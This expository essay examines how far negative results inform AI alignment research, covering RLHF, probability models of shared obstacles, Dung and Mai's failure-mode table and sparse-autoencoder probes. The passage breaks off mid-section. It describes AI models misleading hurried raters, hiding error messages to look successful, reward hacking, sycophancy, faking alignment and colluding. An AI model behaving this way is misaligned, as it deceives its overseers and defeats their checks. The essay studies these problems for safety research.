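# How much negative results about specific methods tell alignment research

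## What counts as a negative result in alignment research?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment method is any procedure meant to help with that, such as a way of training a system or of checking its answers before anyone relies on them. The field is large and scattered. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links into lists, and its compilers also keep track of projects that did not succeed.

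A negative result is a finding that a method does not, or cannot, do what its designers intended. Some negative results concern one model in one experiment, while others are meant to apply to every machine that anyone could build. What a reader should conclude depends on the kind of result and how broadly it applies.

### Training on human ratings

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people grade or compare the model's answers. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score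 highly.

When raters compare two answers, developers usually fit the reward model r so that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give even odds and a large gap gives near certainty. The last step trains the model to raise the average r of its answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

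In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater short of time would approve it, and what score it receives in training. Training directly optimizes only the score, which is a proxy. Many negative results about RLHF concern a gap that develops between the score and either correctness or rater approval.

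### Four kinds of negative result

A null result is an experiment that found no detectable benefit from a method. Machine-learning researchers sometimes reserve "negative result" for this case, in which an experiment failed to reject its null hypothesis. Wen and colleagues report a null result for a probe, a technique for reading warning signs from a model's internal activity. The probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at spotting flawed output from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It did no better than chance against models that had become misleading as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. One good experiment in which a probe helps under the same conditions would overturn this result. The strength of a null result also depends on the experiment's power to detect a benefit, since a small test can easily miss a small effect.

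The main finding of the same paper is a failure demonstration, an experiment that shows a case where a method fails. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with a reward model built from public preference data. They then gave human evaluators three minutes per question. Approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% of the time after.

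A later success cannot refute a demonstration like this, because the method still failed in the case tested. A critic has to show that the experiment went wrong, or that the failure came from something peculiar to the set-up. Several features of this set-up could explain the failure. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and the evaluators were in a hurry. In a parallel experiment on programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the humans agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), which answers part of the worry, but the remaining peculiarities limit how far the finding generalizes.

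Some negative results involve no experiment. A failure story is a concrete, consistent account of how a method could go wrong, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses such stories to test ideas before anyone builds them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives an example in which a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. The essay argues that RLHF works the same way, because people reward what looks good, so training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. To defeat a failure story, a defender of the method must show that one of its steps could not happen, or change the method so that the story no longer applies. The fact that the failure has not happened yet is evidence about how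 likely it is, but does not show that it could not happen.

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method in a stated class can meet a stated standard, given stated premises. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of these from mathematics, control theory, economics and AI. Experiments cannot overturn a correct proof, but the theorem may be irrelevant to a real system if the system violates one of the premises or its users accept a lower standard than the one the theorem rules out. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems they collected were too specific to apply widely or rested on unstated assumptions.

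### Breadth and the standard of success

The breadth of a negative claim and its standard of success matter as much as the kind of result. Breadth is the number of methods, AI systems and conditions the claim covers. The standard of success is what a method must achieve to count as working, which can range from "helps on average" to "never fails". People who argue about whether RLHF "works" often have different standards in mind. Casper and colleagues describe how RLHF became the central technique for refining leading language models but failed to protect them against users who set out to subvert their restrictions.

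The breadth of a negative result is also hard to pin down, because it depends on what counts as the same method. Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome. They call the distinction soft. For example, they class a rater's incomplete view of events as tractable and a rater's susceptibility to being misled as fundamental, although the two problems overlap. A limit of RLHF that is "fundamental" in their sense does not rule out any other method.

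One worry about RLHF, stated as four increasingly broad claims, illustrates the effect of breadth. Establishing one of these claims does not by itself establish the broader ones.

The narrowest claim is that training exploited a flaw in this particular reward model. Wen and colleagues cite a case in which a reward model fitted to upvotes on the Stack Exchange websites led a language model to write longer and worse answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds formatting and emojis to the features that models have picked up in this way. It also proposes a repair that gives the reward model information about the language model's changing internal states during training, and reports win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher on a standard test of chat quality. The original finding is still true after a repair like this, but it matters less.

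Findings of this narrow kind are common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a reward model is only a proxy, and that optimizing it too hard can eventually lower the quality people wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds this pattern across several training methods and model sizes, and treats it as intrinsic to training on preferences. This inference from cases gives good reason to expect a flaw in the next reward model, but each finding covers only the reward models tested.

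The second, wider claim is that training on human ratings fails when raters cannot see the consequences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a version of this. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no error may assume that all went well, and training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

The mathematics is a small change to the formula above. Let G(s) be the true value of everything that happened, s. Standard RLHF assumes that a rater prefers s to s′ with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. A rater who sees only part of s responds to the average value of everything they believe could have happened, given what they saw, so RLHF trains for that average. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, and assume that s fully determines what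 the rater sees. They show that if the behaviour RLHF then favours is worse than the best possible behaviour, it must make results look better than they are, give up some true value to make a good impression, or both.

The theorem applies only under those premises. If developers know what raters believe about the parts the raters cannot see, they can account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues show that the ratings then sometimes contain all the information needed, but in other cases leave enough ambiguity to permit arbitrarily bad results. So the theorem counts against standard RLHF when raters have only a partial view, and against more careful uses of ratings only in some situations.

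The third claim, which is much broader than the second, is that no training on observed behaviour can determine a system's goals. Imagine two systems with different goals that act identically in every situation that arises during training. Any score computed from that behaviour will be the same for both, so it cannot favour the one with the right goals. Brcic and Yampolskiy class arguments of this form under "indistinguishability", because more data does not help when different causes produce the same data. Lang and colleagues mention a related proven result about humans, that one cannot learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions. The conclusion therefore depends on which assumptions hold. For instance, training might reliably produce the simpler of two systems that score equally well, and the argument alone gives no reason to expect this or to rule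 it out.

A claim can reject an entire approach to AI without saying that alignment is impossible. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the entire current approach to AI a dead end for alignment. It also grants that people could in principle build an aligned superintelligence by other means.

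The fourth and widest claim is that no procedure can certify any AI as safe. It is supported by logic, chiefly Rice's theorem, which extends Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every possible program, so it may still be possible to certify a particular program that was built to be easy to check. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees. That is a very high standard, and a method can fall short of it and still be useful.

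### Why the value of these results is in dispute

One side of the dispute emphasizes how many methods nobody has tried. If there are a vast number of possible methods, the failure of one rules out only that method and leaves the others about as promising as before.

The other side holds that a young field learns what its problem is like through failures. Adam Shimi defends this view in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, where he says he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but that the field is still making progress. His examples include computational complexity theory, which advanced more by studying why its problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. A commenter on the essay adds that a proof of unsolvability is also useful, because people then know to do something else.

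This dispute would be smaller if researchers could test each method on the systems that worry them most, but those systems do not exist yet. Shimi has compared the problem to having to cure a disease before it has appeared, with no patients to examine or trials to run. Scientists ordinarily check a theory's predictions against the world, and engineers build something, watch it break and improve it. Alignment researchers can do either only with substitutes, such as current models and toy problems, and must then argue that the results apply to the systems they are worried about. Models have become far more capable since Shimi made the comparison, which helps, but the same problem applies to the systems that will come after them. Trial and error also requires a second attempt, which a sufficiently dangerous system might not allow.

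Trial and error can work well when a fault is visible and reversible, as in the case described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, using a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of the training. Tests before launch generally looked good, as did a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. After the launch the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI saw the problem within days and restored the older version in about 24 hours. Releasing the model was an acceptable way to find a fault that the tests had missed, but it would not be acceptable with a system that could do serious and lasting harm.

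Shimi responds by borrowing ways of producing knowledge from any field that offers them, most of all theoretical computer science. One method he takes from that field is reduction. If one problem is at least as hard as another, then a proof that the easier one has no solution shows that the harder one has none either. He applies this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the thing it measures once people optimise for it. Some critics object that the law assumes a fixed goal, whereas human values shift. Shimi replies that a moving target is presumably harder to hit than a fixed one, so a negative result about the fixed target would also apply to the moving one, though he allows that the ranking of the two problems is debatable.

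He also borrows the idea of a barrier from complexity theory. Researchers in that field have not settled whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, but they have proved that three known techniques cannot settle it on their own. Anyone with a new proof can immediately ask how it gets past those barriers. Shimi reads the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a system's competence does not determine its goals, as a similar barrier. It blocks the argument that enough competence will by itself make an AI want what people want. Someone who expects AI to turn out well without special effort needs another reason, which the thesis does not rule out.

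## How much does one failure tell us when many designs are possible?

Most negative results in alignment cover one method out of what may be thousands, whereas a barrier proved in complexity theory covers many approaches at once. The methods researchers have tried are also a poor sample of the rest, which strengthens the objection that such results deserve little weight. Many were tried first because they were easy to try or suited the models of the day, and researchers can use what went wrong with them to design later methods. Even a long run of failures might therefore tell us little about the methods still to come. John Stuart Mill raised a similar worry about scientific theories in the nineteenth century. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he wrote that besides the hypotheses people have thought of, there are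 probably a thousand equally possible ones that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

How far this objection goes depends on whether methods fail for unrelated reasons, and a little probability makes the difference plain.

### Ten methods, with and without a shared obstacle

Suppose there are ten methods, each with a 0.1 chance of working, and the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so the chance that at least one works is 0.651. If researchers test one method and it fails, the chance that at least one of the remaining nine works is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 0.613. The researchers have learned nothing about those nine, so the estimate drops by less than four percentage points, and only because there is one fewer method to try.

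The objection is right if the methods are independent, but there is reason to doubt that they are. With a hundred independent methods at the same odds, the chance that at least one works would be 0.99997. Anyone who could think up enough designs could then be almost certain that one of them would work, without testing any. Few people believe that about a hard problem.

Now suppose instead that, with probability 0.5, there is a shared obstacle that defeats all ten methods. If there is no such obstacle, each method works with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Each method's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as before, so someone who assessed the methods one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. But the chance that at least one works is lower, at 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.446, and adding more methods cannot raise it above 0.5.

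As before, one method fails. The failure was certain if the obstacle exists and had probability 0.8 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the obstacle exists rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.556. The other nine methods can work only if the obstacle does not exist, which now has probability 0.444. In that case, at least one of them works with probability 1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.866. The overall chance that at least one works is therefore 0.444 × 0.866 = 0.385.

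| Failures so far | Chance that a remaining method works, independent case | Same chance, possible shared obstacle | Chance that the next method works, possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.446 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.385 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.166 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

If methods succeed or fail independently, the next one has a 0.1 chance of working however many have failed. When they may share an obstacle, each failure lowers the chance that untested methods will work. We still learn little from a single failure in either case, and the objection is right to that extent.

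### Finding out why a method failed

The examples so far assume that nobody has investigated why the first method failed. The failure alone lowered the estimated chance of finding a working method by about 6 percentage points, from 0.446 to 0.385. If researchers trace the failure to the shared obstacle, the chance that any of the other nine methods will work falls by 38 points, to zero. If they establish that the obstacle does not exist, the chance rises by 48 points, to 0.866, nearly twice what it was before any tests. Researchers can therefore learn far more from the explanation of a failure than from the failure itself, and some of what they learn may be good news.

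However, finding a bug in the first method is not enough to make the other nine more promising than they were before it failed. Suppose the researchers find a fault peculiar to the first method, which would have ruined it with or without the obstacle. The failure is then no evidence about the obstacle. The probability of the obstacle goes back to 0.5, and the chance that at least one of the other nine methods works is 0.433.

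Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers from a model after it was trained with RLHF, but their experiment doesn't settle how general this failure is. The evaluators may have gone wrong because they had only three minutes, in which case developers can give them longer. If people in general cannot judge a capable model's arguments, every method that depends on human judgment has a problem.

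Platt, a biophysicist, recommended in *Strong Inference* (1964) that scientists settle such questions by writing down the alternative hypotheses, devising an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, running it cleanly, and repeating the process with the hypotheses that survived. He also advised scientists to ask of any experiment they hear about which hypothesis it disproves. He admired the blackboards at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which showed the latest result at the top, then two or three explanations of it or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, then experiments to narrow down the possibilities.

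A failed alignment experiment usually has only a few plausible explanations, all of them testable. The researchers may have implemented the method badly, the model may have been too small, the test may have measured the wrong thing, or the method may face an obstacle that other methods share.

Platt recounts that at a conference in 1958 the physicist Leo Szilard told biologists that there were only about five ways proteins could be synthesized, "not 50", and that a few experiments would distinguish them. A cell biologist protested that no two cells have the same properties. That was true, but as Platt observes, many of the field's later triumphs came from very simple model systems. Alignment designs also differ in countless details, but there are far fewer distinct ideas about why a design should work. An experiment that undermines one of those ideas is evidence against every design that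 relies on it.

Eliminating hypotheses can also go wrong. Platt gives the example of a particle physics theory, one version of which predicted a particle with a third of the electron's charge. Experiments did not find it, and Platt concluded that this version must be rejected. Physicists now accept that particles with that charge exist. These particles, called quarks, stay bound inside larger ones, and the experiments had excluded only free particles with that charge. A null result in alignment can mislead in the same way if it depends on an assumption about where the benefit would have appeared.

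Ruling out a method also differs from ruling out a hypothesis. If exactly one of five accounts of protein synthesis is right, ruling out one makes the other four more likely. But several alignment methods might work, or none might, so the failure of one lowers the others' chances if they may share an obstacle with it and otherwise leaves those chances unchanged.

### Which alignment methods fail together

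Real alignment methods could resemble either of the two calculations. Dung and Mai (2025) examined this question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and knew of no earlier study devoted to it. They were considering defence in depth, which means using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose there are ten techniques, each able to ensure safety by itself and each with a 0.1 chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

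Dung and Mai selected seven techniques. RLHF trains a model on human ratings, and its variant RLAIF uses ratings from an AI guided by written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains a stronger AI on the result. Representation engineering identifies patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals in the world.

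Dung and Mai then asked which of seven failure modes each technique has. They define a failure mode as a condition in which the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The table rearranges the verdicts from their own summary table.

| Failure mode | Techniques that have it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not bear the extra cost of safety (the "safety tax") | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
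| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
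| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalize dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques that are easy to add to current practice, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, share almost all their failure modes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these but are harder to add. Debate and representation engineering fall in between and complement each other, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. According to their table, both techniques are prone to dangerous generalization, so combining them would not protect against it.

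The table gives an idea of how many techniques a negative result might affect. Dung and Mai distinguish general failure modes, which very different techniques can share, from specific ones that affect a narrow family. If experiments showed that people are no easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods, that would be bad for debate in particular, while showing that checking an answer is about as hard as producing it would be bad for four of the seven techniques. The three cheap techniques therefore seem better modelled as possibly sharing an obstacle, and it would be a mistake to count them as three separate chances of success.

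Dung and Mai ran no experiments, and they call their study exploratory and highly uncertain. Some of their verdicts rest on analogy. For example, they judge RLAIF vulnerable to the spread of narrow bad behaviour because it resembles RLHF, though they note that nobody outside the companies knows whether the models in the original study had RLAIF training. Each verdict is only yes, no or unclear. Two techniques with the same failure mode may not fail on the same occasion, so the table cannot be used to estimate a correlation or a figure like the 0.5 in the calculation above. The study leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising further layers because they differ so much from the listed techniques.

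The paper's text and table also disagree in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the discussion, AIs working on separate sub-tasks may be prone to both. Sudden or extreme capability is a failure mode of Scientist AI in the discussion but is marked "unclear" in the table. These discrepancies don't affect the overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, which is the better-supported finding, but they do make iterated amplification and Scientist AI look safer in the table than in the discussion.

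### Weighting methods by their chance of use

People want to know whether the systems developers build will be safe, and most possible designs will never be built. The objection about untested designs gives every design equal weight. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of limiting AI to its 2010 capabilities. That policy would prevent a catastrophe from more capable systems, but it is not viable because too many developers would have strong reasons to ignore it.

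A better measure is the sum Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the chance that developers rely on method i and pᵢ is the chance that it then works. Suppose developers will use one leading method with probability 0.8, and otherwise one of a thousand alternatives. If a negative result lowers the leading method's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance that the system they build will be safe falls by 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percentage points. Someone who gave all 1,001 methods equal weight would estimate a fall of 0.04 points.

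RLHF is close to being such a leading method. Dung and Mai note that it costs little and makes models more useful and less offensive, so companies would want it even if they did not care about catastrophic risk. A failure of RLHF therefore matters more than a failure of iterated amplification, which they say has not yet produced a state-of-the-art system.

The weights are forecasts and can be wrong. An expensive method may become cheap, and Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects could pursue Scientist AI where companies in a race would not. Developers can also switch methods after a bad result, which would make the loss smaller than 32 points. But switching only helps if the new method does not share the fault, and the methods that are easiest to switch to share the most faults with the old one.

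The value of a negative result also depends on how many people work on the method. If a method occupies a large part of the field, as sparse autoencoders did in research on the inner workings of models, evidence that it is failing can free many people to try something else.

### What the failure is worth

Decision theorists value information by the decisions it changes. The value of a result is the expected outcome for someone who chooses after seeing it, minus the expected outcome of the best choice without it:

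value = E[maxₐ E(U | a, result)] − maxₐ E(U | a)

Here a is the action chosen, U is how good the outcome is, and E is an average weighted by probability. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the value is zero, however surprising the result is.

Suppose that the researchers in the example of ten methods with a possible shared obstacle must choose between continuing with these methods and switching to an unrelated approach that has a 0.3 chance of working. Before the first failure, the chance that at least one of the ten methods would work was 0.446. After it, the chance that at least one of the remaining nine will work is 0.385. Both figures are higher than 0.3, so the failure does not change the researchers' decision to continue.

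Suppose they could pay for a study that would show for certain whether the obstacle exists. There is a 0.556 probability that it does, in which case they would switch and have a 0.3 chance of success instead of none. The study therefore raises their chance of success by 0.556 × 0.3, or about 17 percentage points, and is worth buying if it costs less than that gain is worth to them. On these numbers, the diagnosis is worth a good deal to them, although the failure alone was worth nothing.

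If the unrelated approach had a 0.4 chance of working, the first failure would be enough to make switching the better choice, although the gain would be only about 1.5 points. Several failures can also change the decision together even if none of them would alone. With the unrelated approach at 0.3, a third failure in a row would lower the chance for the remaining methods to 0.268 and make switching the better choice, but only in combination with the first two. A researcher who withheld the first failure because it seemed too small to matter would delay the switch.

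A result might change decisions other than which research project to choose. Dung and Mai argue that if the available techniques all tend to fail together, developers should be slower to build and release systems that could cause a catastrophe. A failure could therefore matter to a company deciding when to launch, even if nobody has a better method.

### Whether repeated failure means that nothing works

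In the table above, the tenth method's chance of working after nine failures is 0.024 if there may be a shared obstacle, and 0.1 if the methods are independent. Many failed attempts can therefore be evidence that nothing works, if the tried and untried methods could fail for a common reason. The more varied the attempts, the wider the range of methods this evidence applies to. Nine failed versions of RLHF suggest an obstacle for RLHF, but nine failures of very different methods would be more worrying, because separate problems with each method would be less likely to explain them all.

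The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason for caution about such conclusions, known as the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physics moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's theories. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably missing alternatives too. For alignment, this would mean that even if every known method has failed, there may be one that works that nobody has thought of yet.

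Many philosophers are not persuaded by alternatives that are merely possible. Philip Kitcher asks the sceptic for an actual rival theory, then judges whether it is serious enough to threaten anyone's confidence. A similar demand is fair in alignment, but it is less compelling there. A physicist who keeps using the best available theory usually loses little if a better one turns up later, but a company that needs a working method before it can safely release a system cannot use one that nobody has thought of.

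A formula from Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, helps to decide when "nobody has found one" supports "there is none". Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that no such thing exists, and let s be the chance that the search would have found it if it did exist. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that it does not exist is

1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)).

In Dellsén's example, the probability that there is nothing to find is initially 0.2. If a search had a 0.9 chance of succeeding when there was something to find, its failure raises that probability to 0.714. If the search had only a 0.3 chance, its failure raises the probability to 0.263. A long list of failures is therefore weak evidence of impossibility if the search was poor.

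In a reply to Stanford, Dellsén suggests four signs of a good search: the subject is not too alien to ordinary ways of thinking, the researchers are open to unorthodox ideas, they are numerous and skilled, and they have been looking for a long time. The search for alignment methods does badly on at least two of these, because the field is young and its subject includes minds more capable than any that people have dealt with. Dellsén's formula also assumes that searchers can recognize what they are looking for. Alignment researchers might already have a method that would work on much more capable systems and not know it, because they cannot yet test it there. All this lowers s, so concluding that no method exists would take much more evidence than the failures so far.

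*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) analyses a related argument that physicists use to support theories they cannot yet test, such as string theory. Scientists have searched hard for another theory that meets the same constraints and found none, so they trust the theory they have. The argument depends on how many alternatives exist, which is unknown. Scientists are more likely to find no alternative if few exist. If few exist, they are also more likely to have already found a theory that fits both past and future evidence. Dawid and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and a few technical ones, the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate, except for someone who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

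This works only if the alternatives are distinct. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that differ only in the value of a parameter as the same theory, because otherwise new theories would be easy to invent. Under the same rule, the thousands of possible alignment designs would count as considerably fewer.

The argument can be applied to alignment by treating the number of methods that work as the unknown quantity. Failed attempts are more likely if that number is small, so they should lower our estimate of it. But Dawid and colleagues point out that a search may also fail because the problem is too hard for current science. A failed search can support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

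An example with invented numbers shows how a failed search can make it more likely both that no working method exists and that the problem is hard. Suppose there is an even chance that a working method exists and, independently, an even chance that the problem is hard. If a method exists, researchers find it with probability 0.8 when the problem is easy and 0.1 when it is hard. After they search and find nothing, the chance that no method exists rises from 0.5 to 0.645, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.613. The chance that a method exists is still 0.355, but most of that, 0.290, comes from the case where the problem is hard.

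Like the original theorem, the example assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of whether a solution exists. That is doubtful for alignment, where one obstacle could make working methods both rare and hard to find. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't require this assumption.

The theorem establishes only that the argument gives some support. How much is harder to determine, and depends on what one believed beforehand about the number of alternatives. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the support is significant only if one tunes those beliefs implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. This reply suits particle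 physics, where later experiments have often confirmed theorists' predictions. It is of little use to someone who argues that RLHF must be adequate for very capable systems because nobody has found anything better, since alignment research has no record of success with such systems.

Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system next year doesn't need to settle whether a working method is impossible or decades away, because there won't be one in time either way. A funder has to consider the question, because more money and more varied attempts could help if a method exists but is hard to find, and would be wasted if none exists.

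## What does a failed experiment with one method establish?

The calculations above assumed that a method had failed. In practice, an experiment tests a method together with the code that implements it, the data, the model and the measure of success, and a bad result does not show which of these caused it. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it for physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who later extended it to knowledge in general.

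In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They blamed an unseen planet, which they found in 1846 and named Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they proposed another unseen planet, but nobody found it. The fault lay in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity later replaced. When the two discrepancies first appeared, astronomers could not tell from the observations which one came from an unseen planet and which from a flaw in the theory.

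### Dividing the blame

If a method works and the rest of the experiment is sound, the experiment will show a benefit. So if the experiment shows no benefit, either the method does not work or something else went wrong.

A failed experiment can be weak or nearly decisive evidence against a method, depending on what the researchers checked. Suppose a method has a 0.5 chance of working, everything else in the experiment has a 0.8 chance of being in order, and the experiment shows a benefit only if both are true. The experiment fails with probability 0.6. In a sixth of those cases the method works and something else was at fault, so a failure lowers the chance that the method works from 0.5 to 0.167. If the researchers had been careless and everything else had only a 0.5 chance of being in order, that chance would fall only to 0.333. If they had checked their work until they were 98% sure of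 it, the chance would fall to 0.02.

Bugs are the most ordinary alternative explanation for a failed experiment. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a blog post about AI systems that run their own experiments, describes how the model Grok 4.5 twice discarded a sound idea for speeding up training because of a scaling bug in its own code.

Four checks are the most useful for narrowing down why an experiment failed. One is a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a case where it should succeed. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had already worked on a deliberately corrupted model, so a broken probe probably doesn't explain its failure after ordinary RLHF.

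A strong baseline is a simpler method, run as well as possible on the same task. Researchers mostly use baselines to check whether a new method adds anything, but baselines can also help explain why a method failed. If the baseline succeeds, the task was possible and the data contained what was needed, so the failure is more likely due to the new method or the way researchers applied it.

Repeating the experiment on several models tests whether the failure is specific to one of them, and repeating it at larger scale tests whether the method needed a more capable model or more data. Neither check covers models that do not exist yet, and a method can work better or worse as models get larger.

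### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than each list has numbers, because each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and these directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector h as

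ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each z says how strongly that direction is present. In the classic version, training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zⱼ|. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty pushes most of the z values to zero, so that only a few directions, or latents, are active at once. The hope is that each latent will correspond to something a person can name. Nobody labels the concepts in advance.

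Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into SAEs. In March 2025 the team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These included requests that use a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's restrictions.

They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in h and converts it into a yes-or-no answer, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

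The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single latent did clearly worse. Probes that used a moderate number of latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but scored lower on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

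The team then tested whether the SAEs' training data explained the poor results. The SAEs had not been trained on the model's own side of conversations, so the team retrained them on chat data, both from scratch and by fine-tuning the existing ones. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of h, instead of on h itself. On unfamiliar data, the probe's score was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones, while on familiar data the drop was under 0.003. The SAEs were therefore discarding some information that mattered for the task.

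Several explanations remained. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. The SAEs may have captured the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. They may also have captured accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones, so that training a sparse probe would not reliably select the right latents. Smith and colleagues guessed that the cause was a mixture of these.

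One detail favours SAEs. While inspecting latents, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and found that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from data that an SAE had helped to clean.

#### How far the result extends

A single task on one family of models provides limited evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly, using 113 classification datasets and two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To mimic a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options and checked whether the chosen method scored higher on fresh test data.

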